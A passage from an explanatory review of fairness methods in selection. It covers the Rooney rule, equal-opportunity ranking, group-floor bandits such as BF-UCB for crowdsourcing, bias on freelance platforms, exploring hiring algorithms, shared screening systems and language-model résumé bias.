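
Kleinberg and Raghavan also derive the exact condition for less extreme bias. For two finalists and δ = 1, it simplifies to

2√α × [(1 + c)^(3/2) − √c × (3/2 + c)] > 1, where c = α/β²

| Minority candidates per 100 majority candidates | A reserved place raises quality if β is above |
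|---|---|
| 100 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 8.9 |
| 25 or fewer | no value is high enough |

On these terms, the reserved place raises expected quality only if bias is severe. Even with equal numbers of candidates from each group, the committee must perceive minority candidates' merit as little more than half its true level. The condition is easier to meet with more finalists. It also depends on how merit is distributed. If merit has an upper limit and the groups are equally large, reserving one of two finalist places raises expected quality whenever the pool is large enough.

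Average quality can rise even if most replacements make the shortlist worse, because some newcomers are exceptional. With 30 minority candidates per 100 majority candidates and β = 10, it rises even though the newcomer is better than the person replaced only about 40 percent of the time.

A firm could estimate β from its hiring record. Suppose it hires one person a year for 20 years, always from a pool with half as many minority candidates as majority candidates. Without bias, it would expect to hire six or seven minority candidates. If it hired only two, the most likely value of β is about 2.1 when δ is 1. That is a large bias, but it is below 2.9, the value at which reserving one of the two finalist places starts to raise expected quality.

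This estimate also assumes equal merit. If minority candidates in the pool were weaker on average, the hiring record could look the same, and the firm would mistake the difference for bias. The table would then be too favourable to reserved places.

Besides affecting the quality of one shortlist, a reserved place may help reduce a panel's bias over time. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) models a panel whose bias changes with each selection it makes. Without the rule, the bias falls more slowly as the number of applicants grows, whereas under the rule the speed depends on the length of the shortlist. The rule therefore helps most when a panel picks a few finalists from a very large pool.

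### Ranking that shares the cost of uncertainty

In *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, Rastogi and Joachims (2023) aim to give good candidates in each group the same chance of being overlooked, whereas quotas equalise the number of people selected from each group. They consider rankings that human reviewers use to decide whom to look at first, and assume that each candidate either has merit or does not.

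In one example, a college has 500 places and 12,000 applicants. A model gives 1,000 of the 10,000 majority applicants a 90 percent chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1 percent chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them a 10 percent chance. These probabilities are calibrated, so about 200 of the minority applicants are qualified. But if the college reads applications in order of probability, it fills every place before it reaches any minority applicants.

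Their criterion, equal-opportunity ranking, requires that at every point in the list, the applications read so far include the same expected fraction of each group's qualified candidates. It is the ranking version of Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort each group by probability, and add up the probabilities to get the expected number of qualified candidates in each.
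2. Take the highest remaining candidate from each group, and calculate what fraction of each group's expected qualified candidates the list would contain if that person came next.
3. Add whichever candidate leaves the two fractions closest together, and repeat.

Dividing each group's highest probability by its expected number of qualified candidates gives two numbers, and the gap between the fractions is at most half their sum. For the college, this limit is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

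The next table shows how many applications the college would have to read to find 500 qualified applicants.

| Order of reading | Applications read (majority / minority) | Qualified applicants found (majority / minority) | Total read |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 556 / 0 | 500 / 0 | 556 |
| Same share of each group | 543 / 109 | 489 / 11 | 652 |
| Equal-opportunity ranking | 462 / 840 | 416 / 84 | 1,302 |
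| Random | 4,202 / 840 | 416 / 84 | 5,042 |

Reading the same share of applications from each group barely helps, because the college can identify qualified majority applicants but has to guess among minority ones. Equal-opportunity ranking finds 42 percent of the qualified applicants in each group, as a random order would, with about a quarter of the reading.

This ranking requires more than twice as much reading as going in order of probability. If the college could read only 556 applications, it would find about 213 qualified applicants instead of 500. The method is much easier to defend when extra reading takes little time or money. It also places some majority applicants with a 90 percent chance of being qualified behind minority applicants with a 10 percent chance, so it gives up similar treatment across groups.

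Thompson sampling fully satisfies the φ-fair ranking rule but does not solve this problem. It would rank a qualified majority applicant near the top about eight times as often as a qualified minority applicant, because the model identifies few minority applicants as promising.

The method requires calibrated probabilities in each group and reviewers who recognise merit perfectly and without bias, but the groups need not have equal true merit. The models that supply these probabilities are typically trained on earlier human decisions. If past reviewers underrated minority applicants, a model would underestimate how many of them are qualified, and the ranking's target for that group would be too low. Reading more applications from the less accurately measured group, however, produces new data about it, which can make later predictions more accurate.

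In simulations where uncertainty differed greatly between groups, equal-opportunity ranking kept about 86 percent of the advantage that sorting by probability has over a random order. Rastogi and Joachims also tested the ranking on 2018 census records from Alabama and New York, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for merit. The gap between racial groups stayed close to zero, even when they measured it with people's actual incomes instead of the predictions.

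They then compared Amazon's search results with an equal-opportunity ranking, treating Amazon's own brands as one group and all other brands as the other. Amazon's results were further from equality than that ranking at some positions, possibly in favour of its own brands. This is weak evidence of bias, since the relevance model used product titles, while Amazon may also use star ratings and descriptions.

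### Comparing candidates within their own group

Another remedy avoids comparing scores across groups. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* defines a candidate's merit as their rank within their group, the fraction of the group with lower expected performance. A fair decision maker always picks the candidate with the highest rank. The paper credits a closely related idea to Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), who considered candidates whose scores are visible but not comparable, such as researchers in fields with very different citation counts.

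In the bandit version, one candidate from each of K groups arrives in every round. The algorithm does the following:

1. It uses results from the first half of the rounds so far to estimate how candidates' characteristics affect performance.
2. It predicts each new candidate's performance and estimates what fraction of their group would do worse.
3. It picks the candidate with the highest estimated rank.

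If performance varies continuously and candidates from different groups are independent of each other, a candidate's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever their group. With K groups, each therefore has a 1/K chance of providing the winner. The algorithm needs no separate exploration phase because it keeps choosing people from every group. With d characteristics, the total shortfall in rank over T rounds is at most of order K³ + √(dT), apart from logarithmic factors.

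In the noise example, ranking by score within each group gives the same result as equal selection rates. Raw scores and Bayesian estimates put the members of a group in the same order, so the method is attractive when the employer knows that measurement accuracy differs between groups but doesn't know how large the errors are.

A drawback of ranking candidates within their own group is that it treats every difference between groups as irrelevant. That is reasonable when comparing citation counts in mathematics and biology. It is harder to justify if one group's applicants are better prepared for the job, unless the employer thinks that an unjust lack of opportunity caused the difference. On the crowdsourcing platform, A1 and B1 are each the best in their group. Splitting the 1,000 tasks between them would produce 700 expected successes, compared with 900 if A1 did them all. Ranks also depend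 on who else is in the group, so a candidate's position can improve just because weaker people join.

### Learning a group's bias from feedback

A decision maker might prefer to keep comparing everyone on one scale and correct the scale. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, study a bandit problem in which the feedback itself is biased:

observed result = true result + bias against the group + random error

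The paper's example is a lender that wants to choose borrowers according to whether they will repay the whole loan. The lender learns this only years later, but it soon sees each borrower's down payment, a measure that is biased against one group.

Each arm is a type of applicant, such as younger women or older men. The algorithm explores at random in round t with probability 1/t^(1/3). Otherwise it does the following:

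1. It estimates the observed result for each arm, based on the applicant's characteristics.
2. It estimates the average observed result for each group in the same way.
3. For arms in the disadvantaged group, it subtracts that group's average and adds the other group's.
4. It adds an allowance for uncertainty and picks the arm with the highest total.

Regret, measured by true results, grows roughly as T^(2/3). An algorithm that ignores the bias can keep choosing the wrong people no matter how much feedback it receives.

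The correction works only if the groups' true results are equal on average, and biased feedback cannot show whether they are. Suppose the platform's success rates came from customer ratings. Group A averages 0.75 and group B 0.40, so the algorithm would add 0.35 to everyone in B, raising B1 to 0.85 and B2 to 0.65. If customers are prejudiced against B, this puts B1 almost level with A1, as it should. If the ratings are accurate, the correction wrongly ranks B2 above A2, who succeeds twice as often.

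Schumann and colleagues tested the algorithm on Philippine family income records and on the COMPAS data. After an initial period, it chose arms from the group it treated as disadvantaged about half the time, in line with that group's share of the arms. They could not calculate the regret in true results because neither dataset contains an unbiased measure of merit. A lender could eventually check the correction against final repayments, but only for the people it had lent to.

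## Crowdsourcing: guaranteed shares for groups and merit within them

Crowdsourcing platforms make similar small choices repeatedly, so they can give work to many people and make up for an unfair start. The four-worker example also assumes that the platform assigns every task itself and can accurately tell whether each one succeeded, which is often untrue in practice.

*Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (Hannák, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of platform. Microtask markets such as Amazon Mechanical Turk offer very small jobs, such as labelling an image, often for less than a dollar. Customers give little thought to who does the work, and often have several people do the same task and combine their answers. Freelance marketplaces offer larger jobs, and customers choose one person for each. TaskRabbit covers household jobs such as cleaning, and Fiverr covers online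 work such as logo design. Both show customers a ranked list of workers, with ratings, reviews and often a photograph.

Much of the evidence of merit on these sites comes from ratings, which newcomers lack. *The Global Platform Economy* notes that clients with little evidence about a worker may rely on stereotypes, for example about the worker's country. Algorithms can also shut newcomers out. *Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits* (Banerjee, 2026) reports that common ranking methods can concentrate work on as few as 6 of 100 contractors. Algorithms that explore, by trying out contractors with little track record, can need hundreds of early assignments before they work well.

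### Unequal ratings and visibility

Hannák and colleagues collected about 13,500 worker profiles from TaskRabbit and Fiverr in late 2015 and asked people on Mechanical Turk to label each worker's apparent race and gender from the photograph. They then compared workers with similar records on each site.

On TaskRabbit, white women had 10 percent fewer reviews than white men. Black workers had slightly lower ratings than white workers, with averages of 0.97 and 0.98 out of 1. On Fiverr, black workers had 38 percent fewer reviews than white workers, and an average rating of 3.0 out of 5 compared with 3.3. The Fiverr averages seem to include unrated workers, because the scale starts at 1 but workers without a photograph had a median of 0. Part of the rating gap may therefore reflect a difference in how many workers in each group had been rated.

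TaskRabbit's search results ranked white women and black men lower than white men, but black women higher, and the pattern varied between cities. Hannák and colleagues suspect that the search algorithm relied on biased customer feedback, though they could not see how the algorithm worked. On Fiverr, they found no link between a worker's rank and their race or gender.

Zheng (2025), in *Unmasking Hiring Bias*, analysed 12,799 profiles from Freelancer.com. Women had 51 percent higher odds than men of having received a rating below five stars. Among Indian freelancers, this corresponds to a probability of about 52 percent for women and 42 percent for men. Zheng suggests that clients may judge women's work more strictly. But the analysis did not adjust for the number of reviews, and women had about 19 percent more, which gave them more chances to receive a low rating.

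In Zheng's hiring experiment, a language model wrote pairs of nearly identical profiles with Indian or American names, and people on Mechanical Turk said whom they would hire. They chose the American man over the Indian man in 61 percent of 488 comparisons, and the American woman over the Indian woman in 55 percent of 499. They showed no significant preference between men and women. The choices were hypothetical, but differences in the workers' records cannot explain them.

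A different rating scale may reduce such gaps. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* describes a 2025 *Nature* study by Jun and colleagues of a home-services platform that used five-star ratings to calculate pay. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. When the platform switched, unannounced, to thumbs up or thumbs down, the racial gaps in ratings and income disappeared. The researchers think customers have less room for small, biased deductions when they only have to say whether the work was good. Their online experiments support this explanation. However, the platform data covered only men, and another change around the time of the switch could have contributed. The simpler scale probably loses little information, since Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, reports that 85 percent of customers already gave five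 stars.

Without such a remedy, a platform that learns from ratings must itself correct for their bias. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) points out that measuring the bias can require choosing people who are not the best. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum amount of work would keep providing some of the evidence needed to measure the bias.

### A minimum share for each worker

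Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, guarantee each worker a fixed fraction of the tasks, whatever their merit. If worker i's floor is rᵢ, then after every task t:

tasks given to worker i ≥ rᵢ × t, rounded down

With k workers, each floor must be below 1/k. The platform can add this guarantee to any learning algorithm. Before each task, it checks whether anyone has fallen too far behind their floor. If so, it gives the task to the worker furthest behind. Otherwise, the learning algorithm chooses. This always works because the workers' combined entitlements grow by less than one task each round, while the platform assigns one task each round.

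If each of the four workers has a 10 percent floor, a platform that knows the success rates gives A1 700 tasks and the others 100 each. It can expect 770 successes instead of 900, and it loses 13 successes per 100 tasks for as long as the floors apply.

On the other hand, learning loses the platform very few extra successes, because the floors already require it to try the weaker workers. Patil and colleagues combine their method with the upper confidence bound rule and measure regret against the best policy that respects the floors. In the example, after about 8,000 tasks, the assignments required by the floors provide all the evidence that their proof needs. The total regret from learning is then less than six successes, however long the platform runs.

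Some earlier methods guaranteed minimum shares only in the long run. In simulations, Patil and colleagues found that one of these let the largest shortfall grow for some time before it shrank. This matters because workers who get no tasks in their first weeks may leave, and one reason Patil and colleagues give for minimum shares in crowdsourcing is to encourage people to take part.

Individual floors become impractical when there are thousands of workers. If a platform with 2,000 workers reserves half of its tasks for equal floors, each worker is guaranteed only one task in 4,000. After 1,000 tasks, no worker is guaranteed even one task, although the platform has assigned half of its work without regard to merit. Sharma and colleagues add that suitable individual quotas can be hard to determine.

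### Floors for groups, shares by merit within them

Pokhriyal and colleagues set the floors for groups instead, and use merit to divide the work inside each group. Their rule, bi-level fairness, has two parts:

1. After every task t, each group g must have received at least β_g × t tasks, rounded down, where β_g is the group's floor.
2. When a task goes to group g, each member's chance of getting it must approach a share in proportion to merit.

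With m groups, each floor can be at most 1/m, and the floors must add up to less than 1. The best policy under the rule gives every group its floor, then gives all remaining tasks to the group with the highest expected success rate when its members share the work by merit.

The table shows the result for 1,000 tasks, with a floor of 40 percent for each group and the success rate as the merit function. It also includes the proportional shares without groups for comparison.

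| Rule | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group floors only | 600 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 740 |
| Two-level rule | 360 | 240 | 250 | 150 | 638 |
| Proportional shares, no groups | 391 | 261 | 217 | 130 | 657 |

The two-level rule gives A2 and B2, who get nothing under floors alone, 390 tasks between them, at a cost of 102 successes.

A2 succeeds more often than B1 but now gets fewer tasks, so the allocation follows merit within groups but not between them. This breaks Joseph and colleagues' rule against favouring a worse candidate. A2 gets fewer tasks than B1 whenever B's floor is above 39 percent. The two-level rule still gives A2 and B1 much more similar numbers of tasks than floors alone, which give A2 none and B1 400.

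A low floor creates the opposite problem. With floors of 20 percent, group B gets 200 tasks, because everything above the floors goes to group A. Proportional shares without groups would give B 348, so the two-level rule helps B only if B's floor is above about 35 percent. The rule prevents the best worker in each group from taking all of that group's tasks, but the better group still gets all the tasks that the floors do not reserve.

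Separate groups also limit the effect of new arrivals on workers in other groups. If 96 more workers as weak as B2 joined group B, A1 would keep 360 tasks, while B1's allocation would drop from 250 to about 7. Proportional shares without groups would leave A1 with about 30.

The two-level rule also gives some protection from biased ratings. Suppose customers report only 80 percent of group B's successes, so B1 and B2 appear to succeed 40 and 24 percent of the time. Without groups, B's share of the work would fall from 35 to 30 percent. Under the two-level rule the shares stay the same, because the ratio between B1 and B2 is unchanged and A was already the better group. But prejudice that lowered B1's rating more than B2's would distort the shares within the group, and prejudice against a stronger group could take away all of that group's work above its floor.

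### How BF-UCB learns the shares

The success rates are initially unknown, so the platform has to learn both which group is better and how to divide the work within each group. Pokhriyal and colleagues' algorithm, BF-UCB, combines the guaranteed minimum shares of Patil and colleagues with the FairX-UCB method of Wang and colleagues.

It begins by going through the groups in turn and trying each member once. If a small group runs out of untried members, the algorithm keeps giving it tasks in its turn, using the current estimates. Taking turns keeps every group above its floor, since no floor exceeds 1/m. For each later task, the algorithm does the following:

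1. It checks whether any group has fallen below its floor. If so, it selects the group that is furthest behind.
2. If no group is behind, it gives each group's members optimistic success rates from within their confidence intervals, as FairX-UCB does. It then selects the group with the highest expected success rate under proportional shares.
3. Within the selected group, it calculates each member's share from these optimistic rates and draws one member by lottery.
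4. It observes the result and updates the estimates.

The interval for worker i extends this far on either side of the observed average:

√( 2 ln(4 N_g k_g / δ) / Nᵢ )

Here N_g is the number of tasks the group has received, k_g is its number of members, Nᵢ is the number of tasks the worker has received, and δ is a small failure probability. FairX-UCB uses the total number of rounds instead of N_g, so it must know that total in advance. A platform cannot know in advance how many tasks a group will receive, because this depends on what the algorithm learns.

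When all success rates are above one half and merit equals the success rate, the optimistic rate is the upper end of each interval. A worker with few tasks then gets a larger share than an established worker with the same average, which helps people without a record. But the model assumes a fixed set of workers, and trying each of several thousand people once would take several thousand tasks.

### Two sources of regret

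Pokhriyal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that obeys both parts of the rule, which would produce 638 successes in the example. They split it into two sums:

regret = sum over groups of (expected tasks − guaranteed tasks) × gap to the best group

+ sum over tasks of the loss from wrong shares within the chosen group

When each group divides its work by merit, A succeeds on 78 percent of its tasks and B on 42.5 percent. The gap is the difference between these rates, so each task that B receives beyond its guaranteed 400 lowers the expected number of successes by 0.355.

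For example, equal shares produce 575 successes, a regret of 63. Of that regret, 35.5 comes from giving group B 100 tasks more than its floor. The other 27.5 comes from dividing the work equally within each group instead of by merit: 15 from group A and 12.5 from group B.

For n workers and T tasks, BF-UCB's regret is at most of order

√(nT)

apart from logarithmic factors. The error in a worker's estimated success rate shrinks like one over the square root of the number of tasks they have done. Adding up these errors over N_g tasks in a group of k_g workers gives about √(k_g N_g), and the total over all groups is at most √(nT). The first sum matters less in the long run. Merit has a positive minimum, so every member of a group keeps getting some tasks, and the floor eventually provides enough evidence to show that a weaker group is weaker. This takes longer if the groups are almost equally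 good, which the simple formula does not show.

For four workers and 1,000 tasks, the formula gives a regret of about 63, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dividing the tasks equally gives the same regret without any learning, so the guarantee becomes useful only over longer runs.

An unfair policy can also have low regret, so Pokhriyal and colleagues separately prove that the average gap between actual and fair chances within each group shrinks to zero.

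### The simulations

Pokhriyal and colleagues compared BF-UCB with three other algorithms in runs of 10 million tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times:

- the ordinary upper confidence bound rule, with no fairness requirement;
- a version with group floors that prefers the best worker in the chosen group;
- Wang and colleagues' proportional shares, without groups.

In the larger setting, a majority group had 50 workers with success rates between 0.7 and 1, and a minority group had 10 workers with rates between 0.5 and 0.8. Each group was guaranteed a share of at least 40 percent. The table gives the average long-run results these settings imply once an algorithm has learned the success rates.

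| Algorithm | Minority group's share of tasks | Minority workers with regular work | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upper confidence bound | almost 0% | none | 99% |
| Group floors only | 40% | 1 of 10 | 91% |
| Proportional shares, no groups | 13% | all | 83% |
| BF-UCB | 40% | all | 78% |

In the simulations, BF-UCB also gave the minority workers the most dependable exposure and had the lowest total reward. Pokhriyal and colleagues describe the differences in reward as small, but these settings imply that BF-UCB eventually produces about a fifth fewer successes than the ordinary algorithm.

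The 40 percent floor also gives a large share to a group with only a sixth of the workers. The average minority worker gets 4 percent of the tasks, while the average majority worker gets 1.2 percent despite being better. A minority worker with a success rate of 0.5 gets more than twice as many tasks as a majority worker who never fails. The failure of merit between groups looks minor in the four-worker example, where the groups are the same size, but it can be very large when groups of different sizes have equal floors.

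In the smaller setting, 5 minority and 10 majority workers all had success rates between 0.6 and 0.85. Either group could be the better one, so regret varied widely between runs. The shares within groups settled faster than in the larger setting, where the algorithm had to learn the success rates of 50 workers in one group.

Regret fell as the floors rose from 20 to 30 to 40 percent. Higher floors restrict the benchmark policy as well as the algorithm and leave the algorithm fewer decisions to get wrong, so lower regret does not mean that higher floors reduce performance less. With two groups and floors of 50 percent, the first part of the regret would be zero, because both the algorithm and the benchmark would alternate between the groups.

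### Who sets the floors

The methods of Patil and colleagues and Pokhriyal and colleagues both need a platform, regulator or court to set the minimum shares, since neither derives them from data. Patil and colleagues defend minimum shares with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that a fair rule is one people would accept without knowing their own abilities or advantages. This supports having some minimum, but doesn't determine whether it should be 10 or 40 percent.

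One natural choice is to match each group's guaranteed share of tasks to its share of the workers. In the larger simulation, this would give the minority group a floor of 17 percent, and the average worker in each group would get the same number of tasks. But the pool of registered workers may reflect past discrimination if members of one group gave up after receiving few jobs, so a regulator might prefer to use the group's share of qualified people in the region. The method also cannot guarantee a large group its full share. With two groups, no floor can exceed 50 percent, even for a group with 90 percent of the workers.

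Asking workers may not settle the question either. In the user study reported in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), the most capable team members wanted tasks assigned in proportion to capability. The study does not establish whether less capable members would agree, and the paper recommends that designers consult people in different positions. A platform that consulted mainly its most successful workers would probably find little support for large guaranteed shares.

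Someone must also decide how to measure the floor. BF-UCB's floor is based on the number of tasks, so a group could receive 40 percent of the tasks but much less than 40 percent of the pay if it got the small ones. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) gives tasks different weights and balances the weighted totals between workers. It acknowledges that imbalances could remain if some workers finish their tasks faster than others.

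### Overlapping groups and self-chosen tasks

BF-UCB assumes that each worker belongs to exactly one group, but each person has a race, a gender and an age. Suppose A1 and B2 are men, A2 and B1 are women, and the platform sets floors of 40 percent for men, women, group A and group B. It can satisfy all four by giving A1 600 tasks and B1 400, since each of them counts towards two floors. A2 and B2 again get nothing. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020) makes the general point that such double counting can satisfy all the minimums with fewer selections than their sum.

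Adding merit within groups makes it impossible to satisfy all the requirements. Within group A, A1 and A2 must share tasks in the ratio 9 to 6. Among women, A2 and B1 must share them 6 to 5, and within group B, B1 and B2 must share them 5 to 3. Together, these ratios determine everyone's share and give the same proportional allocation as ignoring groups. Group B gets only 35 percent, below its floor.

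The platform could instead set a floor for each combination of characteristics, such as women in group B. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves, for a broad class of fairness measures, that fairness for every combination implies fairness for each characteristic, but not the reverse. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) finds that if evaluators underrate people according to their combination of characteristics, floors for single characteristics generally cannot restore the full quality of a selection, whereas floors for combinations can come close. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so the guarantee for each becomes as small as an individual floor, and many combinations may have only one or two workers.

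A more basic difficulty is that BF-UCB assumes every worker is available and accepts every task. On TaskRabbit, workers choose their categories, hours and hourly rates, and customers decide whom to hire. The platform controls only who appears in the search results and in what order. It could guarantee each group a minimum share of places in those results, but equal visibility might not lead to equal work if customers are prejudiced.

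Even where a platform offers tasks directly, workers can decline them. Suppose group A accepts every offer and group B accepts half. If B gets 40 percent of the offers, it completes 25 percent of the work. To raise this to 40 percent, the platform would have to send B 57 percent of the offers. That may be a fair correction if B's members decline because the offers arrive while they are caring for children. It is harder to justify if they prefer other work, and a record of declined offers does not show which reason applies.

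## Hiring: few places, lasting consequences and repeated rejection

Unlike a crowdsourcing platform, an employer usually decides on each applicant only once and cannot divide the job among several people. Rejected applicants also miss the experience that the next employer will look for, so one mistaken rejection can affect a whole career.

Selective labels also leave an employer with very little evidence. Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to one large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science between 2016 and early 2019. Recruiters used résumés to choose about 5 percent of the applicants for interviews, and the firm hired 0.6 percent. Of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in the first two years, only 296 have a performance rating in the data.

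People within a firm may also disagree about what merit is. A recruiter may want applicants who will pass the interview, while a manager wants people who will do the job well and stay.

### One pool, several shortlists

Suppose an employer has six applicants, four from group A and two from group B, and can interview three of them. A model predicts each applicant's chance of passing the interview. Similar treatment here means that two applicants' chances of getting an interview may differ by at most five percentage points for each percentage point of difference between their predictions.

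| Applicant | Group | Predicted chance of passing | Ranking by prediction | Equal selection rates | Similar treatment | Predicted chance of staying two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | A | 80% | yes | yes | 100% | 50% |
| Allen | A | 74% | yes | yes | 77% | 60% |
| Archer | A | 72% | yes | no | 67% | 45% |
| Baker | B | 70% | no | yes | 57% | 70% |
| Avery | A | 50% | no | no | 0% | 55% |
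| Brooks | B | 40% | no | no | 0% | 65% |

Ranking gives group B no interviews. Equal selection rates require two interviews for group A and one for group B, so Baker replaces Archer. Under similar treatment, Adams always gets an interview and the employer draws lots for the other two places. The draw leaves out Allen 23 percent of the time, Archer 33 percent and Baker 43 percent.

The choice of rule makes almost no difference to the employer, which can expect 2.26 of the three interviewees to pass if it ranks applicants and 2.24 under either of the other rules. Under ranking, however, a two-point difference decides whether Archer or Baker gets an interview, and real models are rarely that precise. When Li and colleagues trained a model to predict whom the firm would hire, it ranked a successful interviewee above an unsuccessful one only 64 percent of the time.

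In this example, the definition of merit matters more than the choice of rule. If the employer ranked applicants by their chance of staying for two years, it would interview Baker, Brooks and Allen.

### Hiring as exploration

Li and colleagues compared the firm's recruiters with two algorithms that estimate an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. They trained both on the 2016 and 2017 records, then had each select the same number of interviewees as the recruiters did from 39,947 later applicants.

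The first algorithm uses supervised learning, the standard method, and picks the applicants with the highest estimates. The second is a version of the upper confidence bound rule:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual among the people the algorithm has learned from. These characteristics include education, work history, race and sex. Both algorithms updated their estimates after every 100 applicants.

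| Who chose | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Interviewees hired (estimate for algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (All applicants) | 13% | 29% | 58% | |
| Recruiters | 9% | 34% | 57% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4% | 40% | 56% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24% | 33% | 43% | 27% |
| Exploring algorithm, race and sex hidden | 14% | 23% | 63% | slightly under 27% |
| Supervised algorithm with racial quotas | 19% | 24% | 58% | about 10% |

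Both main algorithms also chose a higher share of women (41 percent for the supervised one and 38 percent for the exploring one) than the recruiters did (34 percent).

The last column needs estimates because nobody knows how the firm would have judged people it never interviewed. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

The first comparison covered only applicants whom the firm had interviewed. It compared the half that the exploring algorithm scored highest with the half that a model of the recruiters' preferences scored highest. The firm had hired 17 percent of the applicants who were only in the algorithm's top half and 6 percent of those who were only in the recruiter model's top half. This comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who may have already screened out the worst applicants.

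The second method covers all applicants and produced the figures in the table. Suppose recruiters interviewed one in 20 people with a certain kind of résumé, and the algorithm would interview everyone with that kind of résumé. Each person the recruiters interviewed then counts as 20 people. This works only if the data include everything the recruiters acted on. Li and colleagues consider that plausible, since recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised information.

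The third method uses the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot weaknesses that the data did not show, the strict ones should have picked better people, but they did not. Li and colleagues estimated that, among applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, the firm hired 8.5 percent of those with high exploring scores and 6.3 percent of those with low ones.

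That last difference could be due to chance, given the standard errors of 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points. So could the difference for the supervised algorithm, 8.5 versus 5.6 percent. The evidence that the algorithms choose better applicants therefore comes mainly from the first two methods. The third method gives much stronger evidence that Black and Hispanic applicants lose out under the supervised algorithm. Among these borderline applicants, 4.5 percent of those it scored highly were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9 percent of those it scored low.

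The estimates probably also overstate how many more people the firm would hire. If it hired 27 percent of 2,275 interviewees, it would take on more than 600 people in a period when it hired about 200. A firm without that many vacancies would benefit mostly from holding fewer interviews.

### Merit and diversity

Li and colleagues conclude that a firm need not trade quality for diversity. Their results support this when the exploring algorithm is compared with the recruiters, because it did better on both. A firm choosing between algorithms may still face a trade-off, since the supervised algorithm had an estimated hiring rate five points higher than the exploring one. But this trade-off is uncertain, because the exploring algorithm's choices did slightly better among people the firm had interviewed when the two algorithms disagreed. By the end of the period, the estimated quality of the two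 algorithms' choices was also essentially identical.

"Quality" here means that the firm made an offer and the applicant accepted. If interviewers are prejudiced, an algorithm that predicts their decisions will learn the prejudice. The few performance records don't suggest that recruiters were giving up hiring success to get better workers. Workers whom recruiters preferred tended to receive fewer top ratings, while those with high exploring scores tended to receive more promotions. The ratings result covers only 180 workers, and the promotions result only 233.

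The poor result for quotas is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues applied the quotas to each batch of 100 applicants, which forced the algorithm to take about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however strong or weak the batch was. But the quotas moved only about 17 percent of the interviews between groups. Even if the firm would have hired everyone who lost an interview and no one who gained one, the hiring rate would have fallen from 32 to about 15 percent. The drop to 10 percent must partly reflect something else, such as different choices within each group or noise in the estimate.

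Exploration also does not guarantee a benefit to any group. It helped Black and Hispanic applicants partly because their records were unusual in this firm's data, and the bonus shrinks as the algorithm learns. Li and colleagues point out that gains from the bonus would not last if these applicants proved weaker. Over the 16 months of the test, Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews did not clearly decline.

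### When employers share a screening system

The firm's recruiters differed so much that a lenient one might pass 50 percent more people than a strict one. This is unfair to applicants who get a strict recruiter, but they can hope for better luck at another firm. They lose that chance when many employers share one screening system. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 60 percent of the hundred largest American firms work with the same hiring analytics company, HireVue.

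Suppose 100 equally promising people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer interviews ten of them. If every employer draws lots separately, about 65 people get at least one interview. If all ten use the same ranking, the same ten people get ten interviews each and the other 90 get none. Both outcomes can satisfy group criteria, because in either case each employer could be interviewing five men and five women from an equally divided pool.

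Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer is usually not a serious moral wrong. Arbitrariness becomes a serious wrong when the same algorithm, or several algorithms trained on the same data, shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. On this view, the wrong lies in the pattern across employers, so no single employer can find it by auditing its own decisions.

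In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) propose a way to measure this pattern. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. If two employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of suitable applicants, independent mistakes would leave 4 percent rejected by both. If the employers share a system, both reject the same 20 percent, so the measure is 20 divided by 4, or 5. In their experiments, models that shared training data reliably made more of the same mistakes, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups.

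A hiring system shared by many employers may be less fair than separate methods even if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose ten employers use separate methods that each wrongly reject 20 percent of suitable applicants, independently of each other, while a shared system would wrongly reject only 5 percent. A suitable person who applies to all ten would get an average of 2 wrongful rejections under the separate methods and 0.5 under the shared system. But the shared system would reject one suitable person in 20 everywhere, compared with about one in ten million under the separate methods. Being rejected everywhere is so much worse than being rejected a few times that this could easily outweigh the shared system's greater accuracy. The one-in-ten-million figure is too low, however, because human recruiters often share the same prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent.

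If each employer ran its own lottery among applicants near its cut-off, borderline applicants would have several chances, whereas a single draw by the software company, passed on to all its customers, would give them only one.

### Language models as screeners

Language models could spread the same mistakes more widely, since products from different companies may use the same underlying model. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied characteristics. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. With a fixed cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

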